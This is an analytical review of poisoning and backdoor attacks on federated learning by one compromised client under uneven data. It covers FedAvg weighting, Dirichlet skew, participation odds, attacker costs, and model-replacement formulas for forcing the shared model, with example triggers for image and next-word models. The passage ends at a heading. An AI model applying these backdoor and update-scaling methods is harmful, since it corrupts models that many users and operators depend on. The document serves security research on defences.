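# Attacking federated learning with one insider when client data are uneven

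## Federated learning, uneven client data, and what one insider controls

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without moving the data to one place. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends back only the change in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A central server combines the changes and sends out the improved model. A client may be a phone whose keyboard learns from what its owner types, or a hospital with its own archive of scans. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because the photos and messages on them are useful for training but often too private or too bulky to upload.

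Because this privacy keeps the server from seeing the examples behind an update, the server cannot easily check that a client trained honestly. Suppose an attacker takes over one client, the insider, which continues to take part as a normal member of the federation. How much the insider can do depends partly on how the server combines the updates it receives.

### One round of federated averaging

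The standard combining rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, still ranks it as the most used. Each round of training runs as follows.

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends each of them the current shared model, w_t.
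2. Each chosen client k trains that model on its own n_k examples, usually for a few passes, and ends up with its own version, w^k.
3. The client sends back its update, Δ_k = w^k − w_t.
4. The server averages the updates, weighting each client by how many examples it holds, and adds the average to the old model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here n is the total number of examples that the clients in the round hold. Some implementations send the whole local model instead of the difference, which gives the same result.

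Suppose three hospitals have 600, 300 and 100 scans, and one parameter of their shared model starts at 2.0. Local training changes it to 2.4, 1.8 and 3.0, so the updates are +0.4, −0.2 and +1.0. Weighted by each hospital's share of the scans (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), the average update is 0.24 − 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.28, and the new shared value is 2.28. In a real model, the server repeats this calculation for every parameter, and one of the digit recognisers that McMahan and colleagues trained has 1,663,370 of them.

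The smallest hospital moved its own copy furthest but shifted the shared value by only 0.10, because it holds a tenth of the data. An insider there would have their update scaled down in the same way. The usual answer is to enlarge the update before sending it, which plain FedAvg does nothing to prevent. The scaling also varies between papers. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), the server ignores the clients' sizes and adds η/n times the sum of the updates, where n now counts all the clients in the federation and η is a "global learning rate" that the server sets. In the paper's image experiments, n is 100 and η is 1, so each ordinary update is multiplied by 1/100.

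### Uneven data

FedAvg works best when client data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each client's data look like a random sample of everybody's data. Client data are almost never IID, because each client's data come from one user, place or institution. Client i draws its examples, each an input x with its label y, from a distribution P_i(x, y), and the data are non-IID when P_i differs from one client to another.

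Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, sort the differences between clients' data by which part of the distribution varies. Under label skew, clients hold different mixes of classes; kangaroos, for example, are found almost only in Australia and in zoos. Under feature skew, the inputs differ, as when two people write the same words with a different slant and stroke width. Under quantity skew, some clients hold far more data than others. The same label can also go with different-looking inputs, as when a parked car is covered in snow, and the same input can carry different labels, as when people in different regions judge the sentiment of a phrase differently.

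Real federations probably mix all of these. Most simulated ones concentrate on label skew, which harms training even when nobody attacks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, McMahan and colleagues needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy with IID clients and 229 rounds when most clients held only two digits. Unequal client sizes made their task slightly easier. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. In their most skewed setting, plain FedAvg reached 30.1% accuracy, against 86.0% for ordinary centralised training. Carrying momentum over from earlier rounds on the server raised accuracy to 76.9%. *FederatedFactory* (2026) covers the extreme case where each organisation holds a single class, and reports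 that standard averaging then fails to produce a usable model.

### How experiments simulate label skew

Public datasets come in one piece, so researchers have to deal them out to imaginary clients. The older method limits how many classes a client may hold. McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST digits by label, cut the sorted list into 200 blocks of 300 images and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients. Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, turn the limit into a score, the Heterogeneity Index:

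$$HI(c) = 1 - \frac{c-1}{C_{max}-1}$$

where c is the largest number of classes any client may hold and C_max is the number of classes in the dataset. With ten classes, a limit of ten gives 0, a limit of five gives about 0.56, and a limit of one gives 1.

The more common method today uses the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of proportions that add up to one. A parameter, alpha, controls how uneven the proportions are. In the version used in *Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks* (2019), the experimenter draws a list for each class, with one proportion per client, and divides that class's examples among the clients accordingly. Each client's proportion is its class share, the fraction of the federation's examples of that class that it holds.

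The two tables below illustrate this recipe for ten classes and ten clients, with figures made up to resemble a typical draw. Each entry is the percentage of a class's data that a client holds, so every class column adds up to 100. The last column gives the client's share of all the data, assuming the ten classes are equally large.

Alpha = 0.1:

| Client | Class 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | All data |
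|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 94 | 37 | 0 | 82 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 71 | 0 | 0 | 63 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 14.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 9 | 68 | 0 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 22 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 41 | 0 | 77 | 11.9 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
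| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 15 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |

Alpha = 0.9:

| Client | Class 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 22 | 4 | 41 | 7 | 18 | 3 | 14 | 9 | 11 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 6 | 15 | 1 | 33 | 5 | 12 | 20 | 13.1 |
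| 3 | 31 | 5 | 16 | 2 | 11 | 24 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 26 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 17 | 3 | 5 | 21 | 2 | 38 | 6 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 1 | 35 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 13 | 6 | 19 | 3 | 4 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 19 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 28 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 16 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 18 | 1 | 20 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 15 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 14 | 11 | 3 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 9 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 36 | 7 | 5 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 22 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5.5 |

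At alpha 0.1 an insider at client 4 would hold nearly all of class 6 and no examples of seven other classes. At alpha 0.9 almost every client has some examples of every class, though client 9 still holds over a third of class 7. One measure of this concentration is the expected sum of squared client shares within a class, which for ten clients is (α + 1)/(10α + 1). It is 0.55 at alpha 0.1 and 0.19 at alpha 0.9, about the same as if 1.8 and 5.3 clients respectively split the class evenly. This recipe also produces quantity skew. Of the 50,000 images, client 1 in the upper table has 10,950 and client 9 has 1,000, and FedAvg weights them in proportion to these counts.

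Alpha values from different papers cannot safely be compared. Hsu and colleagues draw a class mix for each client rather than a client mix for each class, keep all clients the same size, and divide alpha by the number of classes before drawing. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) also draws a class mix for each client but does not divide alpha, and it describes alpha 0.5 as severe skew. With ten classes, the same draw would have an alpha of 5 in Hsu and colleagues' notation.

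### What the insider can see and change

Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the insider full control of its own machine. The insider chooses its training data, including the labels, and sets the number of passes, the learning rate and the objective. It can alter the trained parameters before sending them, and it can change tactics from one round to the next. Each time the server selects it, it also receives the shared model and can read every parameter. Its copy goes out of date between selections, which Avent and colleagues call "stale whitebox" access.

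The insider does not control the server's combining rule or the honest clients' training, and it cannot choose which rounds it joins. It normally cannot see the other clients' data or their individual updates. Some published attacks assume that it can see honest updates and tailor its own to blend in. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reject that assumption as impractical in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client before starting its own computation and would risk missing the round's deadline.

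Whether the insider knows the server's defence is more a matter of convention. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that it does, following Kerckhoffs's principle that security should not rest on keeping a method secret. That is a sensible worst case for testing a defence, but a real insider would usually have to guess which one the server uses. There may often be no defence at all. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated-learning platforms and simulators from industry and universities, and record no built-in protection against poisoning for 11 of them.

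An insider commits data poisoning if it changes only its training data and then trains as instructed, and model poisoning if it tampers with the update itself. Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, because the insider could directly send the update that the bad data would produce. Avent and colleagues conjecture that model poisoning is strictly stronger, though they knew of no formal proof. Experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues support the conjecture. With 100 clients, of whom 10 took part in each round, they planted a backdoor by model poisoning from 1 malicious client about as successfully as by data poisoning from 20. Data poisoning still matters because the attacker only needs to influence what a device records, without breaking into its software.

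### Three aims and two measures

In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants only to lower the shared model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, known as main-task accuracy. Much of the literature calls this attack Byzantine, after a term in distributed computing for components that can fail in arbitrary ways.

A narrower aim is to make the model mistake one class for another, such as every cat for a dog. The crude way is for the insider to relabel its own cats as dogs. Main-task accuracy falls only modestly. If a ten-class model is right 90% of the time on every class and then gets one class entirely wrong, its overall accuracy drops to 81%. Anyone who checks accuracy on cats separately will notice the failure at once.

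A backdoor is harder to notice because it changes the model's behaviour only on inputs with a chosen feature or added pattern, known as the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier label green cars as birds while it still recognised other cars. Such triggers occur naturally, so the attacker need not alter the image later. Other backdoors use a small pattern of pixels, which someone must add to each image the model is meant to misclassify. Avent and colleagues point out that the aims overlap in practice, since a backdoor whose trigger appears in every input is an untargeted attack.

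For the two narrower aims, the main measure is attack success rate, the percentage of attacked inputs that the shared model classifies as the attacker wants. Zawad and colleagues apply the trigger to half of the test set and measure how often the model predicts the target class, leaving out inputs that already belonged to that class. Including those inputs can inflate the score. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried a pixel-pattern backdoor by data poisoning, it failed completely but still scored 10%, because a tenth of the images were birds, the target class.

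A success rate should also be reported with a description of its test set. The figures for green cars and the similar image backdoors come from 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three held-out photographs per backdoor, which is weak evidence that the model would misclassify a new green car. Chen and colleagues also object to reporting only the final round's success rate, because attacks under realistic conditions fluctuate and often reduce main-task accuracy along the way.

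### Phones and hospitals

How often the insider takes part in training depends on the type of federation. Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-silo federations, in which a few organisations train together, from cross-device ones, made up of very many phones or other small devices. They put the typical cross-silo federation at 2 to 100 clients, most of which take part in every round. A cross-device federation has a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 in each round, and a given device will probably take part at most once. They judge that a lone malicious client could have an enormous impact in a cross-silo federation but may be insignificant in a cross-device one.

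If 1,000 of ten million phones are selected at random in each of 2,000 rounds, a given phone has a little under one chance in five of ever being selected. If ten hospitals of similar size train together for the same number of rounds, each hospital contributes to every round, with about a tenth of the weight each time.

The best-documented deployments of federated learning are on phones. Avent and colleagues report that by 2019 Google was using it extensively in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple was using it in iOS 13 for keyboard suggestions and for recognising "Hey Siri". Their cross-silo examples, such as drug discovery and mining health records, were applications that researchers had proposed or described, which is weaker evidence of routine use.

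Laboratory federations usually differ from both phone and hospital federations. Bagdasaryan and colleagues use 100 clients with 10 in each round for their image experiments, and Zawad and colleagues use 200 with 20 in each round. An insider in either set-up takes part in about one round in ten, far more often than a phone would and far less often than a hospital would.

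## How threat models set the number of compromised clients

Every poisoning experiment starts from a threat model, which defines what the attacker knows and can do, including how many clients the attacker controls. Researchers express that number in at least four ways.

Some threat models give a count, such as 1 malicious client out of 100. Others give a fraction of the whole federation. In *BadSampler*, Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) allow the attacker up to 10% of all clients and describe that limit as consistent with production systems. A limit can also apply to the clients in a single round, and some defences need this per-round number. Trimmed mean, for example, discards the m highest and m lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, where m is the number of malicious clients in the round. Some experiments also set when a malicious client attacks, either in every round or in a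 chosen run of rounds.

One insider's share of the clients depends on the size of the federation and on whether a paper counts all clients or only those in a training round. In a federation of five hospitals that all train every time, one hospital is 20% of the federation and 20% of every round. Among 100 simulated clients of whom the server picks ten per round, the insider is 1% of the federation, but in each round it is either 10% of the participants or absent. One phone in a million is 0.0001% of the federation, and 0.1% of a 1,000-phone round if the server picks it. A defence that can handle up to 15% malicious clients per round would therefore cover the simulated client and the phone, but not the hospital.

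### How often one insider takes part

Suppose the server picks n of N clients at random in each round. A given client then has a chance q = n/N of taking part. Over T rounds it expects Tq appearances, and its chance of never appearing is

$$(1-q)^T \approx e^{-Tq}$$

where the approximation holds when q is small. With 100 clients, ten per round and 50 rounds, q is 0.1, so an insider expects five appearances and has a chance of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of none. With a million clients, 1,000 per round and 1,000 rounds, it expects one appearance and has a 37% chance of none.

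| Federation | Picked per round | Rounds | Insider's share of clients | Expected appearances | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hospitals | 5 | 50 | 20% | 50 | 0 |
| 100 simulated clients | 10 | 50 | 1% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 34,000 simulated clients | 50 | 500 | 0.003% | 0.7 | 48% |
| 1,000,000 phones | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 37% |

Random selection also makes the insider's appearances irregular. An insider among 100 clients waits ten rounds on average, but about 4% of the time it waits more than 30. An experiment that schedules one attack every tenth round matches the average but omits the long gaps, during which honest training may undo the damage. For the million phones, the same schedule would greatly overstate how often a single insider appears. An attacker would need about 105 malicious phones to have at least one selected in a tenth of the rounds.

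Chen and colleagues use two calculations to show how much the assumption of fixed participation helps the attacker. In both, the server picks 10 of 100 clients each round. If an attack needs at least four malicious clients in a round, the attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting them. (This treats the ten picks as independent. If the server picks ten different clients, 69 are enough.) If an attack needs one client to take part in five consecutive rounds, the chance that the server picks it every time is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000.

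The second calculation is for a lone insider and five rounds named in advance. An attacker with ten of the 100 clients would have at least one of them picked in each of the five rounds about 13% of the time. A fixed schedule therefore helps one insider much more than it helps a group. Liu and colleagues also object to attacks that need the same compromised clients in every round, and designed theirs to work with whichever ones the server picks.

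### Which percentages are realistic for phones

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Back to the Drawing Board* that a real attacker could compromise at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The limit is lower for model poisoning because the attacker has to break into each phone. The earlier work on untargeted attacks that they reviewed assumed 20% to 50% malicious clients, in federations of 50 to 100 clients that all trained in every round.

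"Back to the Drawing Board" uses Gboard, which has about a billion installations, as an example. An attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. The paper's own ceilings, 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, would still amount to a million and 100,000 phones, far more than one insider would control.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue for low percentages of compromised clients mostly on the basis of cost. An attacker could buy 100,000 phones at about $25 each, or $2.5 million in total, and break into them. It could instead rent an existing botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or build one by hijacking a popular app. It would then have to evade anti-malware software and keep its code compatible with an app whose training tasks change often. A team able to do all that could make money more directly by stealing login details or committing advertising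 fraud. Shejwalkar and colleagues think an insider at the company that makes the app is a more plausible route to double-digit percentages, but such a person could probably also control the server, which is outside the usual threat model.

These percentages are informed guesses based on surveys and discussions among specialists, not on a count of compromised devices. They apply to a service that already blocks Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should improve its checks on devices instead of deploying federated learning.

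### What those percentages do to the model

The same researchers tested untargeted attacks at these levels on three datasets. For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, they simulated 34,000 clients, with 50 per round for 500 rounds. For CIFAR-10, they simulated 1,000 clients, with 25 per round for 1,000 rounds. For Purchase, a set of shopping records, they simulated 5,000 clients, with 25 per round for 500 rounds. In the data poisoning attacks, compromised clients flipped the labels on large amounts of data. In the model poisoning attacks, they trained the model to increase its errors, then scaled the resulting update to suit the server's combining rule.

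Against plain averaging, their summary gives these accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in cross-device federations, contrary to earlier claims that one compromised client can stop it from converging. I would not draw so strong a conclusion from these numbers.

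The numbers support this better for data poisoning than for model poisoning, which caused losses of 9 or 10 points on two of the three datasets. Elsewhere the researchers call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a production service. Their FEMNIST figures also conflict. The summary reports losses of 2 points from data poisoning and 10 from model poisoning, but the detailed results show losses of about 5 and 2.

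These losses come from very few poisoned rounds. In the FEMNIST federation, 0.01% is 3.4 clients, but among the 1,000 CIFAR-10 clients it is a tenth of a client, so there it makes sense only as an average rate of malicious updates. At that rate, about 2.5 rounds of the FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 runs include a malicious client, compared with 1.25 rounds of the Purchase run. A single insider among the CIFAR-10 clients would be 0.1% of the federation and would take part in 25 rounds on average.

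The measure of damage is also lenient. Shejwalkar and colleagues compare the best accuracy the model reaches in any round, with and without the attack. They also say that one arbitrarily large update is enough to ruin the shared model under plain averaging, but the best accuracy before that update still counts. The reported loss therefore probably depends a good deal on how early the first poisoned round comes. An operator who kept the best saved version would lose a few points of accuracy, but one who released the final version might release a useless model.

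The chance that a round includes a malicious client also depends on the size of the round. The researchers say production rounds can include up to 5,000 clients, while these simulations used 25 or 50. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, a round of 50 includes at least one about 0.5% of the time, and a round of 5,000 about 39% of the time. The researchers also found that larger rounds made model poisoning worse under plain averaging.

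Their results for servers with a defence are more convincing. They tested trimmed mean, Multi-Krum (which keeps the updates that lie closest to one another) and norm-bounding (which shrinks any update longer than a set limit). At the percentages of compromised clients they judge realistic, no attack lowered accuracy by more than 1 point on any dataset. When 0.1% of clients poisoned the model for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm-bounding and did not fall with the other two. Norm-bounding also needs little more computation than plain averaging. Limiting how much data each client may contribute was enough to weaken data poisoning.

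All of this concerns untargeted attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, so a low percentage of compromised clients is less reassuring for backdoor attacks.

### What a malicious client costs

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, trace much of the disagreement over the percentage of clients an attacker controls to two kinds of attacker. Some researchers assume an attacker who compromises real clients, which hold real data, and controls less than 1% of the federation. Others assume one who adds fake clients, which hold no data, and controls more than 10%. Fake clients are easy to add in large numbers because one computer can emulate many phones. A well-protected service such as Gboard should keep them out, but an application built on third-party code might not.

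The prices come from a scenario in which the attacker buys control of hijacked traffic cameras and routers for $1 each. One device in 100 already runs the target application and holds real data. Botnet owners generally do not know which devices those are, so the attacker has to buy 100 to get one compromised client. A compromised client therefore costs $100, compared with $1 for a fake one.

In a hybrid attack, the attacker compromises a few clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the generated images to fake clients. The attacker uses those images to estimate what honest updates look like and to craft harmful updates that get past the server's defence. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the federation began with 1,000 clients, and the server picked 25 per round for 2,000 rounds. The table shows how many points of accuracy each attacker removed when about 10% of clients were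 malicious. The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter, and the norm-bounding row uses the tighter of two limits tested.

| Server's rule | 112 fake ($112) | 1 compromised, 110 fake ($111) | 5 compromised, 106 fake ($500) | 100 compromised ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 27.0 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.0 |
| Norm-bounding | 26.3 | 29.4 | 34.1 | 37.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 39.8 | 54.2 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
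| Multi-Krum | 1.3 | 35.2 | 47.8 | 49.3 |

Under the median rule, the all-fake attack removed about 0.24 accuracy points per dollar, the attack with one compromised client 0.38, and the fully compromised attack 0.004. Under Multi-Krum, fake clients with no data barely affected accuracy, but fake clients using one real client's data removed 35 points. That client had no examples of three of the ten classes and only one picture of an aeroplane.

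None of these attackers is a lone insider, since even the $111 version has 111 malicious clients in a federation of 1,110. Mozaffari and colleagues left plain averaging out of the comparison because, they say, one malicious client can push its accuracy close to random guessing. Much of the apparent contradiction with Shejwalkar and colleagues comes from how often the malicious client takes part. In this set-up a lone insider would take part in 50 rounds on average, whereas the earlier CIFAR-10 result came from two or three poisoned rounds.

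The damage also varies with the data. On FEMNIST, where each of the 3,400 clients holds one writer's characters, 378 fake clients cost $378 and lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points under the median rule. Adding real data from four compromised clients increased the drop to 4.7 points, for $400.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed prices. If every hijacked device already ran the application, a compromised client would cost the same as a fake one. They also leave out the engineering work that Shejwalkar and colleagues emphasise. Above all, the total cost grows with the size of the federation. At $1 each, enough fake clients to make up 10% of a federation cost $112 with 1,000 honest clients and about $111 million with a billion.

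### Dropping fixed participation

Chen and colleagues reran published backdoor attacks with 100 clients, from which the server picked ten at random each round. The attacker controlled between 1% and 10% of the clients, so the smallest attack used a single insider. They trained for 500 rounds on text and tabular data and 2,000 on images, with no defence. Their main measure was the average attack success rate over the last tenth of the rounds.

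Under idealised conditions, several attacks came close to complete success on many datasets. Under conditions the researchers call practical, the results depended much more on the attack and the data. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, an attack that targets rare inputs stayed effective at every percentage of compromised clients, while three others did much worse. On shopping records, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients succeeded at one percentage, but main-task accuracy collapsed at that percentage. Several attacks still did well on photographs, film reviews and news articles. Compromising more clients did not reliably help the attacker.

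Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to random participation and small malicious percentages, but their comparison cannot separate those causes. The two conditions they define differ in label skew, device speed and connection quality, and the charts for both cover the same range of malicious percentages. The results show that uneven clients make backdoors less dependable, but they do not measure how much an attack weakens when the attacker can no longer choose which rounds to join. The researchers also left out their results for untargeted attacks, which they considered incomplete, and did not publish every attack's settings.

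Even the practical version favors an insider. With ten of 100 clients selected in each round, an insider would take part about 50 times on average in the text and tabular runs and 200 times in the image runs, before allowing for dropped connections. The range of 1% to 10% is also ten to 100 times the ceiling that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for data poisoning.

### The case for larger attackers

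In *FedGuard*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite, that attackers can easily control a large share of devices. They write that more than 90% of registered accounts on some mobile operating systems may already be compromised, and use this to justify a defence meant to work when 90% of clients are malicious.

The evidence for the 90% figure is weak. The source cited is a 2019 paper whose title is about detecting fake accounts when people register for online social networks. Fake accounts are not hijacked phones, and they become malicious clients only if the federated service accepts them as participants. Even if a large share of registrations are fake, few active clients may be fake if the network soon removes those accounts.

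The experiments do not match the argument either. Jiang and colleagues simulate 30 clients that all train in every round, with 10% to 90% of them malicious. Such a federation looks like a consortium of organisations, and at the top of the range 27 of the 30 would be attackers. The test can show how a defence behaves under extreme conditions, but it gives little evidence about whether those conditions arise.

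Still, fake clients could plausibly reach high percentages in a small federation that does not check who joins. There, one person with one real client could add a hundred fake ones for little money, as in the hybrid attack above. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, but they argue that a serious provider would block such accounts. The low percentages therefore depend on good identity checks.

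### One hospital in five

In a cross-silo federation, an attacker can control a large fraction of the clients without a botnet or fake accounts. One compromised hospital in a federation of five is 20% of the clients, a fraction that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider unrealistic for phones.

They nevertheless regard model poisoning as impractical in such federations. The members are organisations such as banks and hospitals, which sign contracts and have professionals to maintain their software. An outside attacker would have to break in and stay undetected throughout training. The other routes they consider are collusion by several members, which would breach their contracts, and hacking by one member, which would risk criminal charges.

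A member can tamper with its own updates without an accomplice or a break-in. It only has to break its contract, and the contract deters it only if somebody can trace the damage, which is hard when nobody else can see its data. Shejwalkar and colleagues also note that a company might gain from making a rival's service slightly less accurate. Such sabotage can belong in a threat model for competing banks even if it is uncommon.

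In their experiments, data poisoning had no effect on cross-silo federations, even under plain averaging. They simulated 50 organisations, each collecting data from the same number of users, and made a small percentage of those users malicious. In their illustration of the most concentrated case, 50 malicious users all send their data to one organisation, so 2% of the organisations are compromised. They did not test a federation of five equal members, where one poisoned hospital would have ten times that weight in every round.

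## How far one client's update can move the shared model

Plain FedAvg does not limit how far an insider's update can move the shared model in a round the insider joins, however small the insider's weight.

### One client can choose the average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single participant can force any linear combining rule to produce any result. A rule is linear if it multiplies each update by a fixed weight and adds up the products, as FedAvg does. Write λ_k for client k's weight and Δ_k for its update. Let client K be the insider, and let U be the combined update that it wants. The insider sends

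$$\Delta_K = \frac{1}{\lambda_K}\Big(U - \sum_{k<K} \lambda_k \Delta_k\Big)$$

The server multiplies the insider's update by the insider's weight, λ_K, which leaves U minus the honest clients' weighted updates. It then adds those weighted updates, so the total is U. The proof holds for a model of any size and for any weights, as long as the insider's weight is not zero.

In the FedAvg example, the three hospitals have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the shared value is 2.0. The two larger hospitals send +0.4 and −0.2, which together contribute 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18. The smallest hospital is the insider and wants to lower the shared value to 1.0, so U is −1.0. Its weighted contribution has to be −1.18, so it sends −11.8. If the server weighted all three hospitals equally, the insider would send −3.2.

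Blanchard and colleagues considered machines in a data centre that train on samples from one common distribution, but their proof does not depend on the data. It requires the insider to know every other update in the round, which a real insider normally does not. If the smallest hospital ignores the others' updates and sends −1.0/0.1 = −10, the shared value becomes 1.18. It misses the target by 0.18, exactly the amount the honest hospitals contributed.

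Researchers agree on the algebra but disagree about how much it matters in practice. Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging robust when the clients are phones, partly because the server rarely picks a malicious one. *MPAF* (2022), a paper on attacks by fake clients, argues in response that even a small chance of disaster invalidates that claim.

### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues turned this weakness into a backdoor attack that does not require the honest updates. The insider trains a complete model, X, which does well on the main task and also contains the backdoor. It then tries to make the server adopt X as the next shared model. With N clients in the whole federation and a global learning rate η, the server's rule is

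$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_k \Delta_k$$

Setting w_{t+1} equal to X and solving for the insider's update gives

$$\Delta_{insider} = \frac{N}{\eta}(X - w_t) - \sum_{honest} \Delta_k$$

The insider drops the last term, which it cannot see, and sends γ(X − w_t), where the scaling factor γ is N/η. If the server takes a plain average of m equal clients, η is N/m and γ is m, so an insider in a round of ten multiplies its update by ten. In the image experiments, γ is 100 even though only ten clients take part in each round.

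Putting the insider's update back into the server's rule shows how large the error is:

$$w_{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{honest}\Delta_k$$

The shared model misses X by exactly the distance the honest clients move it in that round. Early in training that distance is large, because the clients are all learning the same things, such as frequent words, so their updates point the same way. Near convergence, each honest update mostly reflects what is peculiar to one client's data, so the updates largely cancel out. This fits timing tests on a word-prediction model, in which backdoors from the earliest rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last.

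It is only loosely true that the honest updates cancel. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that these updates were almost at right angles to one another, and nine perpendicular updates of length 1 have a combined length of 3. Plain averaging over ten clients would then move the model by 0.3, while the weight of 1/100 in the image experiments moves it by 0.03. The approximation therefore works well in those experiments partly because the server takes small steps.

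Label skew weakens the approximation by making each honest update longer. A client that holds mostly two classes keeps pulling the model towards those classes even after the shared model has stopped improving. These pulls may cancel out across the whole federation, but not necessarily among the few clients the server samples each round. If skew made the nine updates three times as long, the shared model would land three times as far from X.

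Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not compare the attack at different levels of skew. Their closest evidence comes from training an image model that already had 91% accuracy for 100 more rounds. In that time, 28 of the 100 clients submitted a model with only 10% accuracy at least once, and more clients did so when their class mixes were more uneven. This confirms that honest clients can still send models far from the shared one late in training, but it does not show how much that disturbs the backdoor.

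### What one round achieved

The image experiments split CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, which is mild skew. One malicious client took part in one round and trained on 640 ordinary images and at most a few dozen backdoor images. It made six passes over the data, compared with two for honest clients, and used a lower learning rate. Attack success immediately rose to almost 100% with no loss of main-task accuracy, whereas data poisoning by one client in one round failed.

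The success rate then dipped, recovered and slowly declined. The backdoor lasted longer when it used cars in front of a striped wall than when it used green cars, probably because green cars look more like the honest clients' data. The experimenters also gave the attacker every image with the backdoor feature, so no honest client had a correctly labelled example. They say the attack still works without this advantage, but the backdoor fades sooner.

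The next-word prediction experiment used 83,293 Reddit users as clients, with an average of 247 posts each, and 100 of them took part in each round. The data were uneven because of the users' own writing, so this experiment has no Dirichlet parameter. The insider tried to make the model complete a trigger such as "pasta from Astoria is" with the word "delicious". Again, one insider in one round brought attack success to almost 100%. The insider could also plant ten such sentences at once, each with at least 90% success, while main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%.

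The insider does not need to know N and η exactly. In the word-prediction task, where the correct scaling factor was about 100, the attack still had a high success rate with smaller factors, and larger ones did not break the model's ordinary accuracy.

These single-round results assume that the server has already picked the insider. A given Reddit user would have only an 11% chance of being picked at least once in 100 rounds. Eight malicious users, or 0.01% of the federation, would together be picked about once in 100 rounds on average, and they achieved a mean attack success of 50% over those rounds. The advantage over data poisoning is less clear, because the paper is inconsistent about how many malicious users data poisoning needed for a similar result. The introduction gives 400, while the results give 2.5%, or about 2,080.

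### Boosting in every round

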